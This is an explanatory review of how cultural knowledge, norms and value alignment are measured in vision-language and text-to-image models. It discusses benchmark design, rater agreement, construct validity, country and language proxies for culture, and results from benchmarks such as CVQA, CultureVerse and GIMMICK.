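# Measuring cultural relevance and value alignment in vision-language and text-to-image models

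## What the benchmarks measure, and how a score is made

Cultural evaluation measures how well AI systems that read or produce images serve people in different regions and communities. It usually uses a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the responses. Researchers have built benchmarks around food, clothing, festivals, etiquette, religion and moral judgement, and they call the scores names such as "cultural knowledge", "cultural alignment" and "value alignment". Cultural relevance is the umbrella term for how well a model's answers or images fit a community's knowledge, practices and expectations.

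Researchers test three kinds of model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input, such as a photograph and a question about it, and answers in text. A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. An image-text embedding model converts an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers, whose closeness indicates how well the sentence fits the image. CLIP, the best-known example, learned to do this from about 400 million images paired with English text from the web. Researchers also use embedding models to compute automatic scores such as CLIPScore.

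Models' cultural mistakes can harm users. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) begins with usefulness, since a model that lacks local knowledge or ignores local norms fails at the user's task. Uneven performance also slows adoption in new markets and excludes some communities from the benefits. Safety filters can miss an insult that only a local reader would notice, and a model that treats one dominant culture as the default obscures other ways of life. The harm is more immediate for people who want pictures of their own lives. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) warns that users may feel frustration and even psychological distress when a model misrepresents or demeans their culture.

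### Six questions about one dinner

Suppose one user gives a VLM a photograph of a family in Isfahan eating dinner on the floor around a sofreh, the cloth that many Iranian households spread out for a meal. Another user types "an Iranian family eating dinner on the floor at home" into a text-to-image model. The two requests raise at least six separate questions, each about a different construct, which is the quality a test is meant to measure. Each construct has a usual proxy, something easier to record that stands in for it.

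| Construct | Question in this case | Usual proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge | Can the VLM name the cloth and the dishes and explain their use? | Share of questions with a correct answer |
| Understanding of norms | Does the VLM's advice reflect that a guest should not step on the cloth? | Share of situations it classes correctly as acceptable or not |
| Cultural faithfulness | Would Iranians recognise the generated dinner, without errors or caricature? | Ratings from members of the culture, or an automatic image-text score |
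| Geographic diversity | Do a hundred images from the prompt cover the real variety of Iranian homes? | A statistic for how much the images differ |
| Value alignment | If the VLM calls the scene "warm" or "backward", whose judgement is that? | Distance between the model's answers and a group's survey answers |
| Human-centric alignment | Does the system serve the people concerned, in Isfahan as well as in Boston? | An average over a list of principles, or scores by region |

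A good result on one row is weak evidence of a good result on the others. A model may have learned the word "sofreh" from thousands of captions and still advise a guest to walk across one. A model may also generate a hundred pictures of dinner that Iran
ians all find faithful, but that have no variety because the same carpet and the same grandmother appear in every one.

Faithfulness also includes expectations that the prompt leaves unstated. The prompt mentions a family, a dinner and the floor, but an Iranian viewer would probably expect the cloth too. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) calls the stated expectations explicit and the unstated ones implicit, and gives the example of a Hindu wedding that lacks the sacred fire or the priest.

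Questions about values, unlike questions about knowledge, have no single correct answer. Some Iranians may find dinner on the floor intimate and others old-fashioned, so a claim of alignment has to specify the group it applies to. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, require anyone making such a claim to say whose preferences define success. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) takes up the same question for images generated from prompts in several languages. Human-centric alignment is the loosest of the six terms. A system could score well on knowledge, norms and pictures and still fail the family in Isfahan because it works properly only in English.

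Dev and colleagues similarly distinguish accurate knowledge, richness of representation, and skill in applying local norms. They place two other abilities before these: noticing that a request depends on culture, and working out which culture it concerns.

### From construct to score

Nobody can observe cultural knowledge directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought to computing the terms that social scientists have long used for such quantities. A construct is the unobservable quantity, and its operationalisation is the procedure for inferring it from things one can observe. For example, income often stands in for socioeconomic status, but it understates the status of an artist with a small income and a large fortune. A mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation can do real harm. Some US healthcare models selected patients for extra care by predicting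 their costs, on the assumption that cost reflects need. Black patients had much lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, and they made up only 18% of the patients one such model selected.

Jacobs and Wallach also distinguish disputes about how to measure an agreed idea from disputes about the idea itself, which are about values. This distinction is especially relevant to culture, because a formula can make a dispute about values look technical. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore insist on an explicit definition, the "systematized concept", between the broad idea and the measuring instrument, which includes the questions, the scoring rule and the method of averaging. People without technical training can contest a definition much more easily than a scoring script.

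*CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers questions about images. A team that followed its approach would first define culture, then label the Isfahan photograph. *CVQA* defines culture as common-ground knowledge, which is what people in a region generally know about its dishes, history and places. Its dataset has 39 country-language pairs, which keep Mexico-Spanish apart from Spain-Spanish, and the photograph would go under Iran-Persian. A country label represents a culture only crudely, but every later average depends on it.

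A picture already on the web may have been in a model's training data along with its caption, so Romero and colleagues asked contributors for personal photographs where possible and allowed openly licensed ones otherwise. A contributor who knows the culture then writes up to three questions per image, in the local language and in English, each with one correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. For example, "What is the name of the cloth under the dishes?" might have the options sofreh, termeh, gabbeh and chador. All four are words for Iranian textiles, so the model has to distinguish between them. If the wrong options were kimono, sari and poncho, the question would test little more than the ability to recognize a Persian word. A second contributor from the same country-language pair checks each item and removes, among other things, questions that can be answered without the picture.

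Scoring depends on the kind of system. For a VLM that generates text, the researchers take whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. CLIP does not generate text, so they join the question to each option and pick the text whose embedding is closest to the image's. A correct choice scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Accuracy is the mean of these scores, and random guessing would give about 25%. The language of the prompt also affects the score. LLaVA-1.5, a small open model of the time, averaged 49.6% with English prompts and 35.5% with local-language ones. The photographs and the facts tested were the same, so most of that gap presumably reflects how well the model knows each language.

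The choice of how to average results also affects the score. If a model answers 80% of 400 questions from one country correctly and 50% of 200 from another, it scores 70% when every question counts equally and 65% when every country does. Averaging can also hide errors that cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences is off by 60 percentage points for each but still reproduces the overall 50% exactly.

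A generated image has no reference answer to be checked against, so people have to judge it. Nayak and colleagues began with statements about customs from the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource that draws on community interviews. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to turn the statements into prompts, and kept those that at least two of three annotators accepted. Four text-to-image models then produced one image per prompt. Three raters who were born and mostly raised in the relevant country scored how well each image fit the prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1, and noted whether any fault concerned something the prompt stated or something it implied. If the image of the Isfahan dinner received 1, 0.5 and 0.5, its mean would be 0.67, the same as if two raters had given it 1 and the third had rejected it with a 0.

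### Reliability and Krippendorff's alpha

A measurement is reliable if similar inputs yield similar results. Jacobs and Wallach cite an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year, which suggests a problem with the formula more than with the teaching. A VLM's answers are a similarly unreliable measure of cultural knowledge if it chooses "sofreh" when that option is listed first but "termeh" when the options are swapped. Jacobs and Wallach don't cover agreement between raters because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods, but cultural benchmarks have to consider it because ratings are often their only reference.

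The common statistic for such agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the disagreement that raters show (D_o) with the disagreement that chance would produce (D_e):

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Suppose two raters judge whether four generated pictures of dinner look right. Both say yes to two pictures and no to a third, and they split on the fourth, so the observed disagreement is 0.25. Their eight verdicts are five yeses and three noes, and two verdicts drawn at random from the eight would differ with probability (2 × 5 × 3) / (8 × 7) = 0.536. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.536 = 0.53, although the raters agreed on 75% of the pictures. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. For numerical scales, one version of alpha weights each disagreement by the squared distance, so a disagreement between 0 and 1 counts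 four times as much as one between 0.5 and 1.

*K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) repeats Krippendorff's guidance that an alpha of 0.80 or more is satisfactory, values from 0.67 up to 0.80 support tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. Nayak and colleagues obtained 0.32 for fit to the prompt, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score. All three are well below 0.67, though they describe them as comparable to or better than the values in earlier work on cultural image generation. Low values may reflect disagreement among members of one culture rather than careless rating. Alpha also drops when nearly every item should get the same rating. If two raters both approve nine pictures out of ten and disagree on the last, they agree 90% of the time but alpha is 0.

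### Validity and Spearman's correlation

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the construct it is named after, and Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree and has to be argued for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

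Much of the evidence takes the form of correlations between rankings. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Let Iranian raters rank five generated dinners 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and let an automatic score rank the same pictures 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the ranks differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and with five pictures

ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8

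ρ depends only on the order of the scores, so it could still be 0.8 even if the automatic score gave all five pictures high marks and the raters disliked every one. In the data of Nayak and colleagues, the overall rating correlated at 0.68 with fit to the prompt and at 0.45 with image quality, so the raters apparently cared more about what a picture showed than about its quality.

A test has content validity if it covers the relevant parts of what it is meant to measure. A test of Iranian dining that covers only dish names lacks it, because it leaves out manners, occasions and meaning. In *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of a real item from Romero and colleagues, a photograph of a rice cake from the Philippines. The questions cover the cake's name and when people sell it, but not its religious significance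 or who usually prepares or eats it.

Convergent validity requires that different measures of the same construct agree. Two tests of knowledge about Iranian food, for example, should rank models in much the same order. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared 15 VLMs on art criticism in six cultural traditions and found that automated metrics and the scores of an AI judge, a model that rates other models' output, measured different constructs. Measures that agree can still be wrong, because they may share an error. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two crime-risk scores will correlate if both count arrests as crimes.

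A score has discriminant validity if it does not track another construct more closely than the two constructs are related. If a test of Persian etiquette ranks models exactly as a reading test does, it probably measures reading ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examines such patterns across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer-and-scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the analysis distinguished only between AI judges and all other scoring, the effect of a shared concept disappeared. None of these benchmarks was about culture, so the coefficients do not apply to culture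 tests, but two multiple-choice culture tests may also agree largely because both are multiple choice.

A score has criterion validity if it agrees with something outside the test. A faithfulness score would have it if teachers in Isfahan kept the high-scoring pictures for their worksheets and discarded the low-scoring ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides criterion validity into concurrent and predictive forms, and the predictive form concerns performance after deployment. Jacobs and Wallach use the term predictive validity instead and count it as part of construct validity. Evidence for this kind of validity usually has to come from people using the system, and researchers seldom collect it. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers in which 83% of the evaluations covered technical performance, 30% included human-centred evaluation and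 15% combined the two.

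## Country, language and community as stand-ins for culture

Every score in a cultural benchmark applies to some group, so researchers have to decide who belongs to which culture. Most do this through their choice of data, without stating a definition. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 90 papers on language models and found none that explicitly defined culture. The papers relied on two kinds of proxy: demographic ones, such as country, language or religion, and semantic ones, which are topics such as food or kinship terms. A test about Indonesian festivals uses one of each. Among the demographic proxies, 37 papers used region, 35 used language and 17 used both.

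*CultureMINE* (2026), a more recent survey, found that 72.8% of papers relied mainly on language, 22.2% on geography and 5% on anything else. Among papers that cover at most ten places, about half include the United States and India, and 70 of the 79 places appear in five papers or fewer.

The label determines whose photographs a benchmark groups with the one from Isfahan. A country label groups it with photographs from Azerbaijani-speaking households in Tabriz. A language label groups it with photographs from Persian speakers anywhere, including Los Angeles. A macro-region label such as "the Middle East" adds photographs from Cairo and Baghdad. Researchers at the World Values Survey, an international poll on moral, religious and political attitudes, also sort countries into cultural zones, so a benchmark can use one or two countries to represent each zone. A community label can be much narrower,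 such as one village or one congregation.

Survey averages can also serve as ground-truth labels. *ValueGround* (2026) asks VLMs which of two images better matches a country's values, using 224 World Values Survey questions and 13 countries. The "correct" image is the one whose answer option is closer to the country's mean response. If the two options are 1 and 10 on a ten-point scale, countries with means of 5.4 and 5.6 get opposite labels, although their people may answer almost identically. A country split evenly between 1 and 10 has a mean of 5.5, a position none of its people hold.

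Some teams reuse labels from existing datasets. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, takes its regions from the datasets' geographic metadata and lists this among its limitations.

### The case for the country label

Few benchmark papers defend the country label at length, but the case for it seems to rest on three premises:

1. People in the same country share much everyday knowledge and many norms.
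2. Researchers can recruit and screen raters by country.
3. Researchers can compare results between countries.

If all three hold, a model's score on questions about Iran is a reasonable measure of how well it handles Iranian culture.

Shared knowledge is most plausible where the state organises daily life. People in the same country usually have the same public holidays, banknotes and traffic laws, and often a similar school curriculum. *Common to Whom?* (2026) tested how much everyday knowledge is shared across India by asking annotators from the North, South, East, West and Centre 515 questions about eight areas of everyday life. All five regions agreed on only 39.4% of the questions. This is probably the strongest evidence against using country as a stand-in for culture, but the criterion is strict, because one region can prevent agreement. If each region independently gave the usual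 national answer 83% of the time, all five would give it on about 39% of questions (0.83⁵ ≈ 0.39). Indians may therefore share a good deal of everyday knowledge. But a benchmark with similar questions and one "Indian" answer to each would be wrong for at least one region on most questions.

Values seem to vary mostly within countries. *A New Way to Look at the Data*, a psychology paper on comparing groups, cites findings that values and personality traits vary 9 to 15 times as much within countries as between them. If those figures are ratios of variances, nationality accounts for only about 6% to 10% of the variation among people. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* reports mostly the same pattern in the examples people give of a value. Neither result shows that knowledge of dishes or festivals varies as much within countries, so using country as a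 stand-in for culture is harder to justify in a values test than in a food quiz.

Recruiting raters by country is practical, which explains much of the label's appeal. Adilazuarda and colleagues call the contrast between regions and a dominant Western culture sociologically problematic but practically useful for showing that models neglect non-Western practices. But raters' residence or birthplace doesn't establish which customs they know. Requiring raters to live in Iran would exclude an Iranian grandmother in Los Angeles who lays a sofreh every evening and admit a German engineer who moved to Tehran last month. Nayak and colleagues' stricter rule, that raters be born and mostly raised in the country, would admit the grandmother and exclude the engineer, but it would also exclude her grandchildren, who learned the custom in California.

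Comparing countries is also convenient because national figures on wealth and inequality already exist. *Cultures and Persons*, a paper in cross-cultural psychology, says that researchers have highlighted national differences for "purely pragmatic reasons". According to *Community Collectivism*, the psychologists Geert Hofstede and Michael Bond made the stronger claim that distinctions between cultures are useful only for comparing nations. But borders result from wars, treaties and colonial rule. Kurds live in Iran, Iraq, Turkey and Syria, so comparing these countries divides one people among four national scores.

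Comparison also assumes that people everywhere use a rating scale the same way. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha et al., 2025) cites evidence that Chinese and Japanese raters prefer the middle of a scale, while Americans readily give high scores. A text-to-image model could therefore appear worse at Japanese scenes than at American ones just because the Japanese raters gave fewer top marks.

### West Java, Assam and Arabic

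A finer label solves some of these problems. BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge for language models, covers 16 countries and regions and separates West Java, where it asks questions in Sundanese, from Indonesia as a whole. This is sensible for a province of nearly 50 million people, but models can still stereotype a province. Oh and colleagues note that models kept answering questions about West Java with seblak, a spicy dish of boiled crackers. Seblak does come from West Java, so an accuracy score would not reveal that the models had reduced the province to one dish.

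BLEnD also has a separate entry for Assam, in India's northeast. A score for Assam is a poor substitute for a score for India, and the reverse may be equally true. *Common to Whom?* divides India into five regions but does not treat the Northeast as a separate one.

Language labels fail in a different way, because a language's speakers and a region's inhabitants only partly overlap. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, criticise LLM-GLOBE, a test of cultural values in language models, for treating Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture". That label puts Moroccans in the Middle East and leaves out the region's speakers of Persian, Turkish, Kurdish and Hebrew. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a shared competition that extended BLEnD, has separate datasets for Egyptian, Moroccan and Saudi Arabic.

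Country labels sometimes capture differences that language labels miss. BLEnD separates North Korea from South Korea, which a Korean-language label would merge. Oh and colleagues cite a study in which annotators from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and South Africa disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech, although all five countries use English.

### An anthropological audit

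AlKhamissi and colleagues used ideas from anthropology to examine 20 hand-picked text benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by whether they treat culture as knowledge to recall, preferences that surveys can record, something people enact in context, or a source of bias and stereotypes. Most of the prominent benchmarks treat it as knowledge or preferences. The researchers then looked for six recurring faults.

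| Fault | What goes wrong | Benchmarks marked, of 21 listed |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | Data from Reddit, X or Wikipedia over-represent Western, urban and male users | 20 |
| Representation through annotation | A few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 |
| Moral simplification | Rating scales and yes-or-no answers replace moral reasoning | 7 |
| Nation as culture | National borders serve as cultural borders | 6 |
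| Assumed consensus | The majority's judgement becomes the correct answer | 6 |
| Lack of context | Questions leave out history, power and situation | 4 |

These counts are rough. The paper gives the total as 20 benchmarks, but its table has 21 rows, and the table and text do not always match. The text criticises LLM-GLOBE for relying on a few annotators, for example, but the table does not mark it for this. The table also does not mark NormAd, which tests judgements of etiquette in 75 countries, for treating nations as cultures. The benchmarks were selected deliberately, so six cases out of 21 are weak evidence of how common the nation-as-culture fault is. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) covers a somewhat broader set of 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 that mention culture. Of these, 36% used nationality as a proxy, and 28% acknowledged that their own proxy was too coarse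 to capture variation within groups.

AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the national category as "one layer among many", beside local, diasporic and transnational ties. They suggest, for example, comparing how people use a concept such as kinship or freedom in law, religion, activism and everyday talk. They left out vision benchmarks, arguing that images need a different analysis.

### What evaluators would look for instead

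Oh and colleagues object to a "trivia-centered paradigm", in which culture appears in evaluation only as isolated facts or survey answers, and better labels would not resolve their objection. In their view, culture affects what a team tests, how it defines a good answer, and the language and situation in which it runs the test. They cite a finding that 28% of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark that many researchers treat as culturally neutral, requires culturally sensitive knowledge. A chatbot reply that opens with the Korean for "Good question!" may also be grammatical but sound awkward, because the phrase follows English conversational habits. A team that translates a quiz into Korean and compares accuracies will miss this problem.

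The argument rests mostly on examples, and Oh and colleagues accept that factual knowledge is important. It also creates a practical problem, because if every choice in an evaluation is cultural, a team needs a way to decide which ones to examine. Zhou and colleagues suggest the more modest goal of localization, meaning adapting a particular application to a stated audience. They note that for a healthcare chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality.

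Zhou and colleagues also doubt many of the "facts" that benchmarks attach to a label. Some teams collect statements of the form "in this group, people believe that" from the web. These statements record what people, often outsiders, find worth saying about a group. The resulting datasets miss customs that nobody thinks to mention. They can also include reputations that have outlasted the way of life that produced them. Pittsburgh's unpretentious image, for example, goes back to an industrial working class, but many of its residents now work in health care and universities.

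For images, Yadav and colleagues examined 35 papers and found that many did not ground their categories or methods in the study of visual culture. They propose that evaluators consider who defines the culture, what objects an image contains and how people make and use them, what those objects symbolise, how different viewers interpret them, and how their meanings change over time. Iranians, for example, use the word "sofreh" for both an everyday dinner cloth and the ceremonial spread at a wedding, so a VLM that correctly answers "sofreh" for a picture of each may still not distinguish an ordinary meal from a wedding.

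Yadav and colleagues suggest testing symbolism with pairs of captions, such as "a white bird in flight" and one that presents the bird as a dove of peace at a rally. The model has to pick the caption that conveys the cultural meaning. They ran no experiments, and their example describes the dove as a universal symbol of peace, an assumption that a real benchmark would have to check. Another of their examples distinguishes meanings by country. A circle made with thumb and forefinger means "OK" in the United States and is deeply offensive in Turkey or Brazil.

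Dev and colleagues propose a way to use such labels without making them part of the definition of culture. They first define cultural intelligence as a set of abilities, then choose observable indicators for each ability, and only then decide on prompts and scores. Labels can be as specific as the request requires. A question about a Christian wedding in Kerala needs both a place and a religion, and an answer about Kerala weddings in general would be wrong. The word "poriyal", the name of a vegetable dish, indicates a Tamil context even if the user names no place.

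This scheme treats variety within a country as something to measure. A good answer about a typical Indian breakfast would mention parathas in the north and idli or dosa in the south, whereas a multiple-choice test with one "Indian" answer would reward a model for choosing only one of these. The framework is still a proposal without results, and some of its recommended answers are broad national generalisations. For example, it would have a model advise Dutch employees to disagree with their boss directly and Japanese employees to do so indirectly.

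### Naming the country in a photograph

Some studies use the label itself as the right answer. In *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked several VLMs to name the country where each photograph was taken, using geotagged images of 211 countries and territories from the Country211 dataset. They used open-ended and multiple-choice questions, along with multilingual and adversarial (deliberately difficult) versions of the task. Performance varied significantly, which they attribute to biases inherited from the models' pre-training data and scale.

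The study is evidence that VLMs recognise some places better than others, but rankings of countries on such a task need care. If a model correctly places 30 of 100 photographs from one country, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points. Guessing one country too often also inflates that country's score. Suppose a model answers "United States" for 80 of 100 American photographs and for 400 photographs from elsewhere. Its accuracy on American photographs is 80%, but only 17% of its 480 "United States" answers are right.

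The task is much weaker as a test of cultural understanding. A VLM could place the Isfahan dinner in Iran because of the Persian print on a milk carton, without knowing what the cloth is for. Another could explain the cloth correctly but guess Afghanistan, where families also eat around one. Road signs, plants and licence plates can also reveal a location. OpenAI originally assembled Country211, whose labels include Antarctica, to test how well CLIP could locate photographs.

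*Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies a similar task to pictures of people. It compares each picture with texts such as "A person from China" and records which country the model associates most closely with the picture. A face does not reveal a nationality, so the task often has no right answer. It can be useful for exposing stereotyped associations between appearance and country, but a high match rate would be poor evidence of cultural awareness.

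### The country as a sampling unit

The most defensible use of a country label is to record where the data came from. Wu and Bodhwani argue more generally that demographic labels are best used to define and audit a reference population, and that they do not establish that a group has one standard viewpoint. *Worldwide divergence of values* shows how a study can group people by country without assuming they share a viewpoint. It compared each country's mean values with the global mean, and separately measured how far individuals' answers lay from their own country's mean. This variation within countries was rising in some and falling in others, which the national means alone would not show.

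A sampling unit still needs a good sample. If a country consists of separate groups, the national share who give some answer is

national share = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each w is a group's share of the population and each p is the share of that group who give the answer. Suppose 30% of people in Tehran and 80% of people in the countryside would expect a sofreh in a picture of an ordinary dinner. In a rater pool that is nine-tenths Tehrani, 35% expect the cloth (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80%). In an evenly divided pool, 55% do. The majority "Iranian" answer changes although nobody has changed their mind.

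A team that records its raters' region, language and religion can detect this problem and, if each group is large enough, reweight the results. It can also publish the group figures beside the national one. If it records only nationality, it can accurately report what "Persian-speaking raters recruited in Iran" preferred, but it cannot tell whether a family in Tabriz would agree.

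## Cultural knowledge: question-answering benchmarks and the regions they cover

Cultural knowledge is the ability to recognise and explain a community's objects, places, foods and customs. Most benchmarks test it by asking a VLM questions about photographs. Recognising and explaining are separate abilities, and a model may have only one of them. For example, many Iranian families celebrate the new year in March with a haft-sin, a table set with seven things whose Persian names begin with the same letter. A VLM might identify the apple, garlic and sprouted wheat in a photograph without connecting them to the holiday. Or it might explain the haft-sin well when a user types the word, but describe a photograph of one as a buffet.

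### Recognising an object and knowing about it

*CultureVLM* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests recognition and cultural knowledge separately, using a dataset called CultureVerse. For a picture of Peking opera, the recognition question asks which traditional performance it shows and offers four Chinese opera styles. The knowledge question does not name the art form and asks which instrument traditionally accompanies it (the jinghu, a small fiddle). A "scene reasoning" question asks what a character's face paint and costume might symbolise.

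GPT-4o, a 2024 model and the best of the 16 tested, scored 84.7% on recognition, 90.9% on knowledge and 96.2% on scene reasoning, so the questions meant to go deeper were easier. Liu and colleagues suggest that the internet has more text than pictures about culture for models to learn from, and that the scene descriptions help them. Implausible wrong options may contribute as much. In the question about opera face paint, they include "the weather conditions in the story" and the importance of technology, which someone who has never seen an opera could rule out.

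*VULCA-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order. The benchmark contains 7,410 pairs of artworks and critiques from eight cultural traditions and divides understanding into five layers, from visual perception to philosophical aesthetics. In pilot tests, models did consistently worse on the upper three layers than on the lower two. Whether knowledge looks harder than recognition evidently depends on how hard the questions at each level are.

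*Tanawpamana* (De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the fact constant and changing only the input. It asked seven VLMs which part of the Philippines a heritage site is in, giving them either the site's name or a photograph, with the same four options. Every model did worse with the photograph. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 83.6%, and GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each dropped 24 percentage points. For many sites, then, the models had learned the fact but could not retrieve it from a picture.

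### Seven global benchmarks

CVQA, a multiple-choice test by Romero and colleagues, covers 30 countries and 31 languages. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (2024) introduced CulturalVQA, in which the model writes a short answer instead of choosing from options. Annotators supplied about three reference answers per question.

In GlobalRG, presented in *From Local Concepts to Universals* (Bhatia, Ravi and colleagues, 2024), a model does two tasks instead of answering questions. It retrieves images of a universal concept from many countries, and it marks where a culture-specific object appears in a picture. *WorldCuisines* (Winata, Hudi and colleagues, 2024) covers only food. ALM-bench (Vayani and colleagues, 2025) aims to cover as many languages as possible, and *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) reports results on 39 of ALM-bench's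 languages.

CultureVerse starts from Wikipedia, while *GIMMICK*, by Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, starts from UNESCO's records of intangible cultural heritage. These records include rituals, festivals, performing arts and crafts such as Yuki-tsumugi, a Japanese silk-making technique.

| Benchmark | Coverage and size | Images and questions | Answer format | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
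| CVQA (2024) | 30 countries, 31 languages; 10,374 questions | Contributors' own or openly licensed photographs; questions by community members | Four options | LLaVA-1.5 (2023): 49.6% in English, 35.5% in local languages |
| CulturalVQA (2024) | 11 countries, English; 2,378 questions | Curated images; questions by annotators | Free text | GPT-4V (2023): 43% to 72%, depending on the country |
| GlobalRG (2024) | 50 countries for retrieval, 15 for locating objects; 3,591 images | Images of universal and local concepts; no questions | Retrieve an image or mark an area | Large differences between cultures |
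| WorldCuisines (2024) | 189 countries, 30 languages; 1.15 million items | Pictures of dishes; questions from templates | Name a dish or its origin | No topic except food |
| ALM-bench (2025) | 100 languages | Web images; questions mostly by a language model | Several formats | Llama 3.2 11B (2024): 78.5% in English, 17.4% in Amharic |
| CultureVerse (2025) | 188 countries; 31,382 test questions | Google Images; questions by GPT-4o, checked by people | Multiple choice | GPT-4o (2024): 84.7% on recognition, 90.9% on knowledge |
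| GIMMICK (2025) | 144 countries, English; 7,239 items in six tasks | UNESCO images and videos; questions by GPT-4o, checked by people | Free text and multiple choice | GPT-4o (2024): 25.4% on image questions |

Published sizes for CVQA vary slightly. Schneider and colleagues and a survey, *When Continue Learning Meets Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025), both give 10,374 questions. Liu and colleagues list 9,044 questions and 28 countries, probably from an earlier release.

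The table's scores are all for models from 2023 and 2024, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but they still show how much a score depends on the test. GPT-4o answered about nine in ten of CultureVerse's questions correctly but only a quarter of GIMMICK's image questions. CultureVerse is multiple-choice, whereas GIMMICK counts an answer as correct only if it begins with the expected word. That word is often a rare local term, and a spelling variant counts as an error. When Schneider and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the answers more leniently, scores rose, but the differences between regions remained.

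The two benchmarks also show very different regional gaps. On CultureVerse, GPT-4o scored 88.7% for Africa and 90.9% for the Americas. On GIMMICK's image questions, the largest open models averaged 24.0% for Western Europe and North America and 9.3% for sub-Saharan Africa. These results come from different models, and GPT-4o's high overall accuracy also leaves little room for a regional gap. The gap also depends on the task within GIMMICK. When models only had to choose the country a tradition comes from, the larger ones scored around 90% and regional differences were minimal.

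CulturalVQA's results are closer to those on GIMMICK's harder tasks. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) summarises GPT-4V's scores as ranging from 43% to 72% across countries. In Ethiopia, the country with the lowest scores, the best proprietary model scored almost 30 points higher than the best open one.

Part of the regional gap seems to arise because models don't recognise which country a picture comes from. When Schneider and colleagues told them the country, accuracy on the image questions rose by about half in most regions and nearly doubled for some models in sub-Saharan Africa. These models had apparently learned more about African traditions than they could retrieve from the picture alone.

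### Questions from communities, databases and language models

Community members can write about things that no database lists. For *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) hired native speakers living in the countries concerned and asked them to use their own photographs where possible. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for Poland with the PoVisLE benchmark. Nearly 30% of its pictures come from annotators' private collections rather than the web.

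This method is slow, and a few people's habits can determine what counts as correct. PoVisLE had two main annotators and 12 others who contributed less. Kołos and colleagues acknowledge that insiders prefer the customary name for a thing. Poles call the prefabricated housing blocks of the socialist era "wielka płyta" (large panel), so a technical description that is also correct may be marked wrong. Tonja and colleagues recruited annotators through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and required fluent English. These annotators probably differ from the many Africans who speak no English and do not work online.

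Databases make much larger tests possible, but they also favor some kinds of cultural knowledge over others. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract cultural concepts from Wikipedia and kept those that appeared at least twice in a country's documents. They also asked GPT-4o whether each concept could serve as a symbol of the country, "unique and very famous" there. Florence Cathedral easily passes such a filter, but an ordinary Italian breakfast probably would not, even though a visitor is more likely to need help with the breakfast.

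A language model can also write the questions, with people checking them afterwards. The share of questions that pass these checks has varied widely. In CultureVerse, annotators judged between 93.2% and 98.6% of GPT-4o's questions correct, depending on the type. GPT-4o also wrote the questions for GIMMICK. Schneider and colleagues discarded weak questions automatically, then people reviewed 4,114 of the remaining ones and kept 2,233 (54%) after two rounds.

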